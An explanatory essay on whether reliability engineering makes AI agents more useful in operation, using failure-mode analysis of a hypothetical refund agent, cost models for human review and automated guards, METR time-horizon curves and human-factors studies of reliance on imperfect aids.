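# Does Reliability Engineering Make AI Systems More Useful in Operation?

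## Reliability engineering and what it means for an AI system to be useful

Reliability engineering is the study of how systems fail and how to make their failures rarer, less severe and easier to detect. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals and armed forces depend on it. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calculates that a person who flew every day at that risk would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

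Engineers now apply the same methods to AI systems, including agents, which take a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. The work costs money and takes time, and some of it slows the system down or stops it from acting. Finding out whether its users end up better off requires evidence, which is hard to interpret without exact terms.

### What a reliability claim contains

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In Electropedia, the standard vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, *reliability* (2015) treats it as an ability, and a companion entry treats it as a probability, written R(t), of performing as required from time 0 to time t. The period can also be measured in operating cycles or distance.

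The task is often the natural unit for measuring an agent's reliability. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 99% of requests correctly. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it handles a hundred requests without a mistake is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. A manager who hears only the 99% figure may wrongly plan for an error-free run.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence.

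Failure has to be defined first because people disagree about what counts as one. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the dispute reached a tribunal in British Columbia. An engineer who counted only crashes and timeouts would have logged that conversation as a success. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover bad processes as well as bad results, so an agent that paid the right refund after opening another customer's file would still count as having failed.

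The operating envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the claim covers. An agent's success on English requests about clothing is no evidence that it can handle French requests about plane tickets. Ideally the system would detect when it is outside its envelope and decline to operate, but the National Academies point out that the detector may also be a machine-learned component that makes errors.

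Evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. It goes out of date because a new model version, a revised policy document or a changed tool can invalidate earlier results.

Reliability is easy to confuse with accuracy, the share of answers a system gets right on some set of cases. An average hides where the errors fall. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, describe an auditing system that reports 87% mean accuracy and could be dependable on routine reconciliations while it fails unpredictably on the complex ones, where most of the risk sits. (They also cite a Princeton study in which recent gains in the capability of agents brought only small gains in reliability.)

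The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and count a system as safe when that risk falls below what society will tolerate. The textbook chapter *Safety* uses an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson to show that a more reliable system can be less safe. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A thinner tank with a relief valve may be safer. A system can also be safe without being reliable, as when an AI agent is switched off and does no harm but also does no work.

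Security is a system's resistance to people who want it to fail. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) separates intentional failures, which attackers cause, from unintentional ones, which have causes such as design flaws and incomplete testing. A failure rate from ordinary use is an average over the messages ordinary users send, but an attacker who finds the one message in a million that triggers a bad refund will send it every time.

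### A failure analysis of a refund agent

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. Two examples from Electropedia are a valve that "does not open" and an engine that "does not start". Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing and ranking failure modes. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes how an analyst breaks the system into its functions, lists how each could fail, traces causes and effects, and scores each mode for severity, frequency of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The analyst multiplies the three scores into a risk priority number and then proposes fixes.

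In a hypothetical online shop, an agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and calls a payment tool. The scores below use Anderson's (2001) 1-to-10 scales, on which a severity of 5 means the customer complains, an occurrence of 6 means one event in 100, and a detection score of 10 means almost no chance of catching the failure. The rates are invented.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
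|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the wrong amount | 6 | 6 (1 in 100) | 7 | 252 |
| Pays an impostor | 8 | 3 (1 in 25,000) | 8 | 192 |
| Refuses or delays a refund the customer is owed | 5 | 6 (1 in 100) | 3 | 90 |

The detection scores reflect who has a reason to report the problem. Customers complain at once if they receive no money but seldom write in if they receive too much. An impostor has reason to keep quiet, so the shop may learn of the theft only when the real customer asks about the order.

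Wrong refund amounts top the list, and the shop finds that they occur because the language model calculates refunds from the text of the conversation. The engineers move the calculation into ordinary code that reads the returned items from the warehouse record, and they add a nightly check of payouts against that record. Severity stays at 6 because a wrong refund costs as much as before. If occurrence and detection both fall to 3, the product drops from 252 to 54, and the impostor problem becomes the next one to work on.

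The shop could instead have kept the model's arithmetic and had a clerk approve every refund. With the same nightly comparison and an occurrence score of 4, the product for wrong amounts would be 72, which is nearly as good. But refunds would now wait in a queue, and if one in 25 missed its promised date, the occurrence score for refused and delayed refunds would rise from 6 to 7 and the product from 90 to 105. The analysis includes these delays only because somebody listed an unpaid refund as a failure, and it doesn't count the clerk's hours at all.

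Multiplying the scores is also somewhat questionable, because they are ranks, and equal steps between ranks don't represent equal changes in what they measure. On Anderson's occurrence scale, going from 6 to 5 means a fivefold drop in frequency, while going from 4 to 3 means a tenfold drop. A critical failure that scored 9, 2 and 5 would also come to 90, the same as the late refund. The car industry's own standards group has moved away from relying on the product. In its manual for machinery, AIAG (2012) suggests not using it as the primary measure of risk and recommends against setting thresholds on it. The list of failure modes, with their causes and fixes, is probably more useful than the ranking.

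### Beyond the single analysis

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that FMEA works forward from individual components and functions, so it can miss accidents in which no single part appears to have broken. Pan and colleagues describe one such accident, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

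System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts instead with the losses analysts want to avoid. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps: analysts name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, map who or what controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and work out how each could come about. In the refund shop, one unsafe control action would be a clerk approving a payout while the screen shows yesterday's version of the order. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a class of AI tools that carry out hazard analyses, and identifies hazards including an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

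Neither analysis does much good if it stops at release. In a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), staff record each failure, engineers find the cause and change the system, and the records then show whether the failure came back. The US Department of Defense's *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* states that the aim is to prevent recurrence.

Reliability growth is the improvement that such repairs produce over time. Electropedia's *reliability growth testing* (2015) describes the cycle: test until something fails, analyse the failure, correct it, test again. To see whether growth is real, engineers fit a model to the failure counts. A simple one, which Pan and colleagues apply to driverless-car records, is

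expected failures in month t = x(t) × exp(α + βt)

where x(t) is exposure, meaning how much the system was used that month. The constant α sets the starting rate, and each month multiplies the failure rate by exp(β), so a value below 1 means growth. Suppose the shop counts 30 wrong refunds in January and 30 in June. That looks like no progress. If payouts rose from 3,000 to 30,000 a month, though, the rate fell from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and exp(β) is about 0.63, an average improvement of 37% a month.

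Several of these terms need to be reinterpreted for AI systems. Exposure may be tool calls or hours of task time instead of miles. Collections of AI incidents usually lack exposure figures, so Pan and colleagues use them to classify causes, not to compute rates. A repair may be a round of retraining, a revised policy or a tighter limit on what the agent can do. Replacing a pump leaves the rest of an engine as it was, but retraining can change a model's behaviour on tasks it already handled correctly, so engineers who retrain a model to fix wrong amounts have to retest everything else the change might have affected. AI systems can also age without any part of the software wearing out. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sentiment on social media and gets worse because its users' slang has changed.

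The most consequential change concerns abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to a person, when failure seems likely. Pan and colleagues would count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and hands the case over. That seems right for a single doubtful case. But an agent that handed over every case would have a perfect reliability record while doing no useful work, so reliability cannot also serve as the measure of usefulness.

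### What counts as useful

Operational usefulness is what a deployed system delivers net of failures, checking, delay and cost. The nearest precedent comes from weapons buying, where the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) separates effectiveness, which is roughly whether a system can accomplish its mission when everything works, from suitability, which is the extent to which everything does work when needed. A fighter jet that wins every engagement but spends most of the year in the hangar scores well on effectiveness but poorly on suitability. Boston and colleagues use measures that apply more closely to AI agents: correct results, proper procedure, and efficiency, in which they include the burden of human review.

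Researchers measure usefulness by outcomes (patients correctly treated), output (tasks finished per day), hours in service, or the tasks people are willing to entrust to the system. None of these is safe to use alone, because output can rise while quality falls, and people can entrust a system with work it does poorly. This second problem is a form of over-reliance, in which people accept errors that their own judgement or a check would have caught.

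Invented figures for the refund shop illustrate the calculation. The agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and saves $3,000 of clerks' time. Ten refunds a day are wrong, at $60 each, which reduces the saving to $2,400. If a clerk approves every refund, wrong amounts fall to one in 2,500 and cost $24 a day, but the approvals take $1,000 of labour, leaving $1,976. If engineers instead move the calculation into code, at a cost equivalent to $100 a day, errors cost about $2 and the shop keeps roughly $2,898. Both changes make the agent far more reliable, but the approvals make it less useful because they cost more than the errors they prevent. If each mistake cost $200 instead of $60, the approvals would also save more than they cost.

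### Three kinds of reliability work and two hypotheses

Reliability work on AI systems comes in three kinds, and the refund shop could use any of them against wrong amounts.

- **Finding and repairing failures.** The shop moves the calculation into code. Most of the expense comes once, and the agent stays free to do everything it did before.
- **Warning or abstaining.** The agent passes a case to a clerk when the order record and the customer's account disagree. Each warning takes somebody's attention, including each false alarm, where nothing was wrong.
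- **Restricting what the system may do.** The shop caps refunds at $50 or requires approval for all of them. The restriction falls on every case in its scope, including the large majority that the agent would have handled correctly.

Some measures are hard to classify. A button that reverses a mistaken payout makes failures less severe but no less frequent, and it belongs with repair because it leaves the agent free to act. The US military standard for system safety has a similar ordering. As reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, it puts eliminating a hazard by design first, then altering the design to reduce the risk, then adding engineered safety features. The list in *MIL-STD-882C*, an earlier edition, continues with warning devices, then procedures and training. This order ranks measures by how well they reduce risk and does not specify how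 much work is lost by using each one.

According to the complement hypothesis, more reliability work makes a system more useful in operation. Defence procurement gives some reason to believe this. The National Research Council reports that systems that miss their reliability requirements need more maintenance and spare parts, and can be placed under operating limits that restrict how commanders use them. A former director of Pentagon testing estimated that adding 2.4 hours to the mean time to failure of one Seahawk helicopter model would save $592.3 million over 20 years. That figure is a projection from an official arguing for more attention to reliability, so it is better evidence of what engineers expect than of what anyone has observed.

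According to the trade-off hypothesis, more reliability work makes a system less useful in operation, because the added checks, delays, refusals and engineering hours outweigh the benefit of preventing failures. Pentagon buyers have at times acted as if they believed something close to this. Half of the 52 major systems that the testing office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full production. The council's panel agreed that effectiveness should come before reliability but thought the Pentagon had taken this too far.

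Evidence can count against either hypothesis if it compares the same kind of system, on the same work, with more and less reliability engineering. If failures and net output both fell, that counts against the complement hypothesis. So does a safeguard that took substantial resources and prevented nothing, although it provides little evidence about whether reliability itself reduces usefulness. If the added engineering left users with more finished tasks or better outcomes, even after accounting for the resources spent on checking, that counts against the trade-off hypothesis. Neither a lower failure rate nor a lower benchmark score is enough by itself to settle the question. Each hypothesis may well hold for some systems and fail for others, but that position is testable only when its defender names the condition that reverses the result, such as the cost of a mistake in the refund shop.

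## Theory: when more reliability should add to usefulness and when it should subtract

### When a review pays for itself

A little algebra turns the refund shop's decision about approvals into a general rule. Suppose a task done correctly is worth V, a failure that nobody catches costs C, and the system succeeds with probability p. An operator who uses the output unchecked can expect to make

pV − (1 − p)C

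per task, which is more than zero when p > C/(V + C).

Suppose a reviewer charges k per task and catches every failure. A caught failure earns nothing but does no damage, so the operator can expect to earn pV − k per task. Review saves an average of (1 − p)C per task and costs k, so the operator does better without it once p > 1 − k/C.

With V = $10, C = $200 and k = $3, unchecked use breaks even at p = 0.952, and review costs more than it saves once p exceeds 0.985.

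| Success rate p | Earnings per task, unchecked | Earnings per task, reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −$11.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.96 | $1.60 | $6.60 |
| 0.98 | $5.80 | $6.80 |
| 0.99 | $7.90 | $6.90 |
| 0.999 | $9.79 | $6.99 |

At 0.96 the system would make four times as much money with a review as without one. A manager might still conclude that it needs no review, because it makes money unchecked.

When a reviewer catches every failure, an extra percentage point of success is worth only 10 cents a task, because the failures were already harmless. Without a reviewer, it is worth $2.10. Raising the success rate from 0.96 to 0.98 therefore earns the operator 20 cents a task, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 earns another $1.10, provided the operator then drops the review. A company that keeps the reviewer out of habit will gain almost nothing from the improvement and may wrongly conclude that reliability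 work isn't worth the money.

An operator needs data to know when to drop the review. After 200 tasks with no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, which is just enough to meet the threshold here. If an uncaught failure costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 0.9985, and the operator needs about 2,000 tasks without a failure to have the same confidence.

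The model's least realistic assumption is that the reviewer catches every failure. Under that assumption, the system is worth using from p = 0.3 upwards. If the reviewer catches only half of the failures, the system with review is worth using only from p = 0.936, and review stops being worth doing at p = 0.97. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that people miss errors, so the range in which review helps is probably narrower than the table implies.

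### Guards that block good work

An automatic guard, such as a safety filter that screens a model's outputs, costs little to run but makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it catches half of all failures and also blocks a share b of good outputs, whose value the operator then loses. The guard saves (1 − p)C/2 and gives up pbV, so it pays only if

b < (1 − p)C / (2pV).

With the same V and C and no reviewer, the limit on the share of good outputs a guard can block is about 10% when p is 0.99 and about 1% when p is 0.999. A guard that blocks 5% of good outputs therefore adds about 50 cents of value per task to the less reliable system and subtracts about 40 cents per task from the more reliable one. The guard changes from a complement to a trade-off at p = 0.995, because a more reliable system produces fewer failures to catch and just as many good outputs to block.

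A guard that raises earnings before a repair can therefore lower them afterward. At p = 0.99, the system earns $7.90 a task. The 5% guard alone raises this to about $8.40, and a repair that lifts p to 0.999 raises it to $9.79. Doing both yields $9.39, less than the repair alone. A company that repairs its system but never reviews its old guards could lose money this way without noticing, because the guards would still catch real failures.

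Guards are easier to justify if they pass suspicious cases to the $3 reviewer instead of discarding them. This roughly triples the tolerable false-alarm rate, to 33% at p = 0.99 and 3.3% at p = 0.999. Guards are also easier to justify if they are reserved for costly failures. If an uncaught failure costs $2,000, the tolerable false-alarm rate at p = 0.999 goes back up to 10%.

### Long tasks

Small failure rates compound over the steps of a long task just as they do over a run of refunds. If any failed step ruins the task, raising an agent's success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the share of 100-step tasks it completes from 37% to 90%. With a perfect reviewer, that improvement is worth $0.09 on a one-step task, while on a 100-step task with the same V and k it raises earnings from $0.66 to $6.05. Dropping the reviewer would require a failure rate of about one in 6,600 steps.

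This arithmetic assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent with a 0.99 chance of success per step would complete about 60% of the tasks instead of 37% if it noticed and redid half of its failed steps.

Researchers rarely know an agent's success rate per step, so they measure whole tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the research nonprofit updates as it tests new models, reports 50% and 80% time horizons. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, which is usually several times less. To estimate it, METR runs each AI repeatedly on software tasks that people have also attempted, then fits a curve of the form

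log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α reflects the AI's overall ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, so it depends on the curve having the right shape.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Ord's model borrows from survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail. It assumes a constant hazard rate: for each minute of human time in the task, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. If that rate is h, the probability of success on a task of length t is

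S(t) = exp(−ht)

as in radioactive decay. Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / h, which is the 50% horizon. Setting it to any other success rate q and dividing gives

T(q) = T(50%) × ln q / ln 0.5.

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work, it has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of completing all three. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two.

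METR's 80% horizons were shorter than the half-life model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord thought was within the noise. The gap was wider for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the half-life model predicts 44 minutes.

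Gus Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the hazard rate can change as the task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(ht)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. If κ is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every AI model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It implies that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which are the tasks an operator would most like to hand over unchecked.

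The choice of curve matters more as models improve. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows what 27 hours would mean under each curve. METR's curve uses a slope of about 0.6, the average from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and the Weibull curve uses a κ of 0.6.

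| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (Ord's half-life) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

The estimates at 80% are within about a factor of two of each other. At 99%, which is close to the success rate needed to do without the reviewer in the model above, they differ by a factor of 17. Existing data can't show which is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven, and estimated that telling them apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The version of METR's suite that Hamilton used has 228. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

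The 80% figures are also open to dispute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), shows that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, even though METR's curve assumes a steady rise in difficulty. Where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small change in the required success rate can move the horizon a long way. A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The growth trend looks more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

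A horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. In a note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. The models also did worse on the work in the November tests that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The company figures rest on Naam's reconstruction, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but a large gap between well-defined tasks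 and ordinary work is plausible.

It matters to an operator whether a 50% success rate means an even chance on every task or a mix of tasks the system always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had pointed out that such a mix can make the hazard rate appear to fall during a task even if it is constant within each one, because the harder tasks drop out first. An operator who could identify the tasks GPT-5 always gets right could hand those over without review, while running the agent again on the tasks it always fails would achieve nothing.

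### Work that passes through many hands

Most output depends on several people or machines, and the economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that this makes reliability more valuable in some firms than in others. Kremer named the theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leaving out capital, the production function is

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

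where B is what the firm would produce if every stage went perfectly and each q is the quality of the work at one stage, which can be read as the chance that the stage goes right. Because the terms multiply, a failure at one stage wastes good work at all the others. A firm can't make up for it by hiring two mediocre workers in place of one good one.

Suppose an insurer handles claims in five stages and uses an AI system for one of them. Raising the system's success rate from 0.90 to 0.99 increases output by 8.6% of B if the other stages each succeed 99% of the time. If they each succeed 70% of the time, the same improvement adds 2.2% of B, because most claims go wrong at another stage. Reliability work on AI should therefore increase output most in organisations that already run well. For the same reason, a cheap but error-prone system does the most damage there, so findings from one well-run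 hospital or software team may not apply to a chaotic one.

Kremer's function assumes that nobody can spot a bad stage and redo it, but software often allows this. If a test reliably detects failures, an agent with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed within three attempts 97% of the time, so quantity does substitute for quality. The O-ring logic applies best to payments, surgery and other work in which people discover errors too late to try again.

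### When people spend safety on speed

So far the operator's behaviour has stayed fixed while the system improved. Several theories deny that it would.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that US regulators had required in new cars during the 1960s. He argued that drivers who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, which offsets the benefit. He estimated that the rules had not reduced total road deaths, because a rise in pedestrian deaths offset the fall in deaths among car occupants. Later evidence is less favourable to the theory. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that US seat-belt laws had reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign that drivers compensated. People probably offset some safety gains, but they seem to rarely offset them fully.

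The same thing could happen with agents. A team whose agent succeeds at 99% of steps might give it 10-step tasks, and it would complete about 90% of them. If engineers raised the per-step figure to 99.9%, the team might move to 100-step tasks, and the agent would still complete about 90%. The share of failed tasks would not show the improvement, because each task would now contain ten times as much work. This risk compensation is compatible with the complement hypothesis, because the team has chosen to use the added reliability to get more work done. It becomes a problem when the longer tasks do more damage when they fail, particularly if the damage falls on others, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

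Robert Trager and co-authors have built this into models of competition between AI developers. Each developer chooses how much to invest in safety and how much in performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the market but also makes a disaster more likely. A discovery that makes safety cheaper reduces the risk at any given level of performance. But each developer can then push performance further, and may feel obliged to because its rivals can too. If developers raise performance enough in response, the total risk goes up. This result describes what could happen under certain assumptions, so it can't show that any actual safety discovery has backfired. But it is a reason to be careful with the word "useful", since a change can benefit each developer's customers while making everyone else less safe.

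In a 2009 book, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in everyday work. He argued that people never have enough time to be as thorough as their instructions require, so they take shortcuts. These shortcuts are usually how the work gets done, but occasionally they cause an accident. Investigators then blame the shortcut, even though it had worked on hundreds of ordinary days.

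Hollnagel's argument counts more heavily against extra checking than against reliability work in general. If one clerk has eight hours to approve 1,000 refunds, each gets about 29 seconds. A new rule requiring two minutes of checking per refund would take about 33 hours a day, so the clerk will skim most of them. The shop still pays for the review but catches fewer errors, and its managers may believe that every refund has been properly checked. Repairs built into the system are less exposed to this problem because code that reads the warehouse record takes none of the clerk's time.

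### Would a capable enough system be reliable anyway?

If models keep improving, dedicated reliability work might be wasted. A model that rarely makes mistakes needs no reviewer, and a guard would mostly block good work. The algebra above gives this limited support, because the value of a reviewer and a guard both shrink towards zero as p approaches 1.

In the Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability is independent of raw capability. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and say that a highly capable system can lack these qualities while a less capable one can have them within its operating envelope. For example, two agents may both have an average accuracy of 50%, but one always completes the same half of the tasks while the other has an even chance on every task.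 An operator can therefore give the first agent only the tasks it always completes, whereas the second agent has no such tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency by running each task several times, computing its success rate r, and averaging (2r − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. But capability and consistency aren't fully independent under this formula, because an agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96. So the reply is strong for agents that often fail but weakens as failures become rare.

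It holds up better for the severity of failures. If an agent fails once in a thousand tasks, that failure may be a badly formatted report or a deleted customer database, and you can't tell which from the failure rate alone. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint. In the delegation model, if a failure on a $10 task costs $2 million, unchecked use breaks even only at a success rate of 0.999995. Limiting what the agent can delete might reduce C far sooner than better training could raise p that high.

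Waiting for more capable models also takes time. On METR's current trend, a task that the best models complete half the time today would reach a 99% success rate in about two years under the half-life model and about three under the Weibull curve. For a task that never changes, the objection is probably right in the end, though an operator who waits must either forgo the model or tolerate its failures for several years. In practice, operators also change the tasks. If they keep giving a model the same work, p rises until the reviewer and the guard subtract more usefulness than they add. If they lengthen the tasks as fast as the horizon grows, p stays the same, and reliability work is worth as much as before.

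## Laboratory experiments with people who rely on imperfect aids

The number of failures a human reviewer misses depends on how often the system fails and how well the reviewer knows its weaknesses. Psychologists have studied this for decades by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong, such as a collision alarm or a program that labels photographs, and comparing how well they do with and without it.

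### How often an aid has to be right

The best-known estimate, about 70%, comes from a 2007 synthesis by the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes their method. Wickens and Dixon included only experiments that had a comparison group or session with no aid, and in which people could see the raw data for themselves and knew that the aid made mistakes. Rein and colleagues counted 16 such studies, which supplied 35 comparisons.

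Each comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few scored 2 or −2, where a study had tested several levels of reliability. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. "Reliability" in this literature means the share of an aid's judgements that are correct, which an engineer would call accuracy.

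Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* that experiments often find people do worse with advice than without it, although they should do at least as well because they can always ignore it. Some people follow bad advice, and even those who end up rejecting it have given it some of their attention.

The 70% figure is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Rein and colleagues redid the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison and added three others, which left 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They estimated a break-even point of 65%, close to the original, but with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from one research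 group using similar tasks. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a break-even point.

The table covers every comparison in their data where the aid was right 60% to 71% of the time. Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.8 is large, and a negative number means people did better without the aid.

| Task | Aid correct | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Side task while flying a simulated aircraft | 60% | −2.37 to +0.37 |
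| Side task while operating a drone | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | +0.07 |
| Searching an artificial display | 67% | +2.89 to +3.23 |
| Side task while flying a helicopter | 70% | 0 to +0.97 |
| Driving | 71% | +1.07 |

Aids that were right two-thirds of the time barely helped air traffic controllers but greatly helped people searching an artificial display. Imperfect aids harmed performance when people were doing several things at once, perhaps because they had less time to check the advice, though the helicopter pilots were also busy and their performance did not suffer. Using 70% as a threshold for releasing an AI product means averaging over differences much larger than the effect of a few points of reliability.

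The percentage also depends on what you count. Rein and colleagues wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more air traffic controllers. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, but below 39% when they didn't. The refund shop would have the same problem with an impostor detector. If one refund in 25,000 goes to an impostor, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.996% of the time.

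The upward slope is better supported than the break-even point. Across the 34 comparisons, an extra ten percentage points of reliability went with an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations. The relationship was still significant, though only just, after Rein and colleagues removed the two most extreme results. This favours the complement hypothesis, but reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and the studies differed in many other ways.

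People can also get too little out of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that also estimated its own certainty. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias toward either answer. Participants used it so badly that their results came close to those of the least efficient strategies the researchers had modelled, while people working in pairs made much better use of each other's help. An operator who buys a more reliable system may therefore see only part of the improvement, even when the system reports how certain it is.

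### Over-reliance and the failures that remain

People also make the opposite mistake and rely on an aid too much. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports a bird-identification experiment in which people were significantly better at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart on their own than when an AI suggested an answer. The AI was wrong on four out of five of those pictures. Participants were able to catch these errors but deferred to the AI, which the researchers had told them was 90% accurate overall.

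Higher reliability can make this problem worse for the failures that remain. People who check a system that fails on one case in five keep finding errors, which gives them a reason to keep checking. If the system fails on one case in a thousand, they rarely find an error and naturally check less. They may also lose track of what the system is doing and be slow to take over when it stops working.

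Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors looked for this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They compared degrees of automation, from machines that only draw attention to information to machines that also interpret it, recommend an action or carry the action out. Because the experiments used different measures, they ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments). Workload and people's awareness of the state of the system both tended to fall as automation increased.

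In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the pattern as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall": the more a task is automated, the worse people perform when the automation fails. Performance fell most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure seems to come from only two experiments.

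Degree of automation differs from reliability. A company can make an agent more reliable without giving it more of the job, and the meta-analysis is not direct evidence about that change. It is more relevant to what companies tend to do next, which is to give the improved agent longer tasks and more authority. A clerk who once calculated refunds and now only watches an agent pay them will probably be slower to take over when the agent fails.

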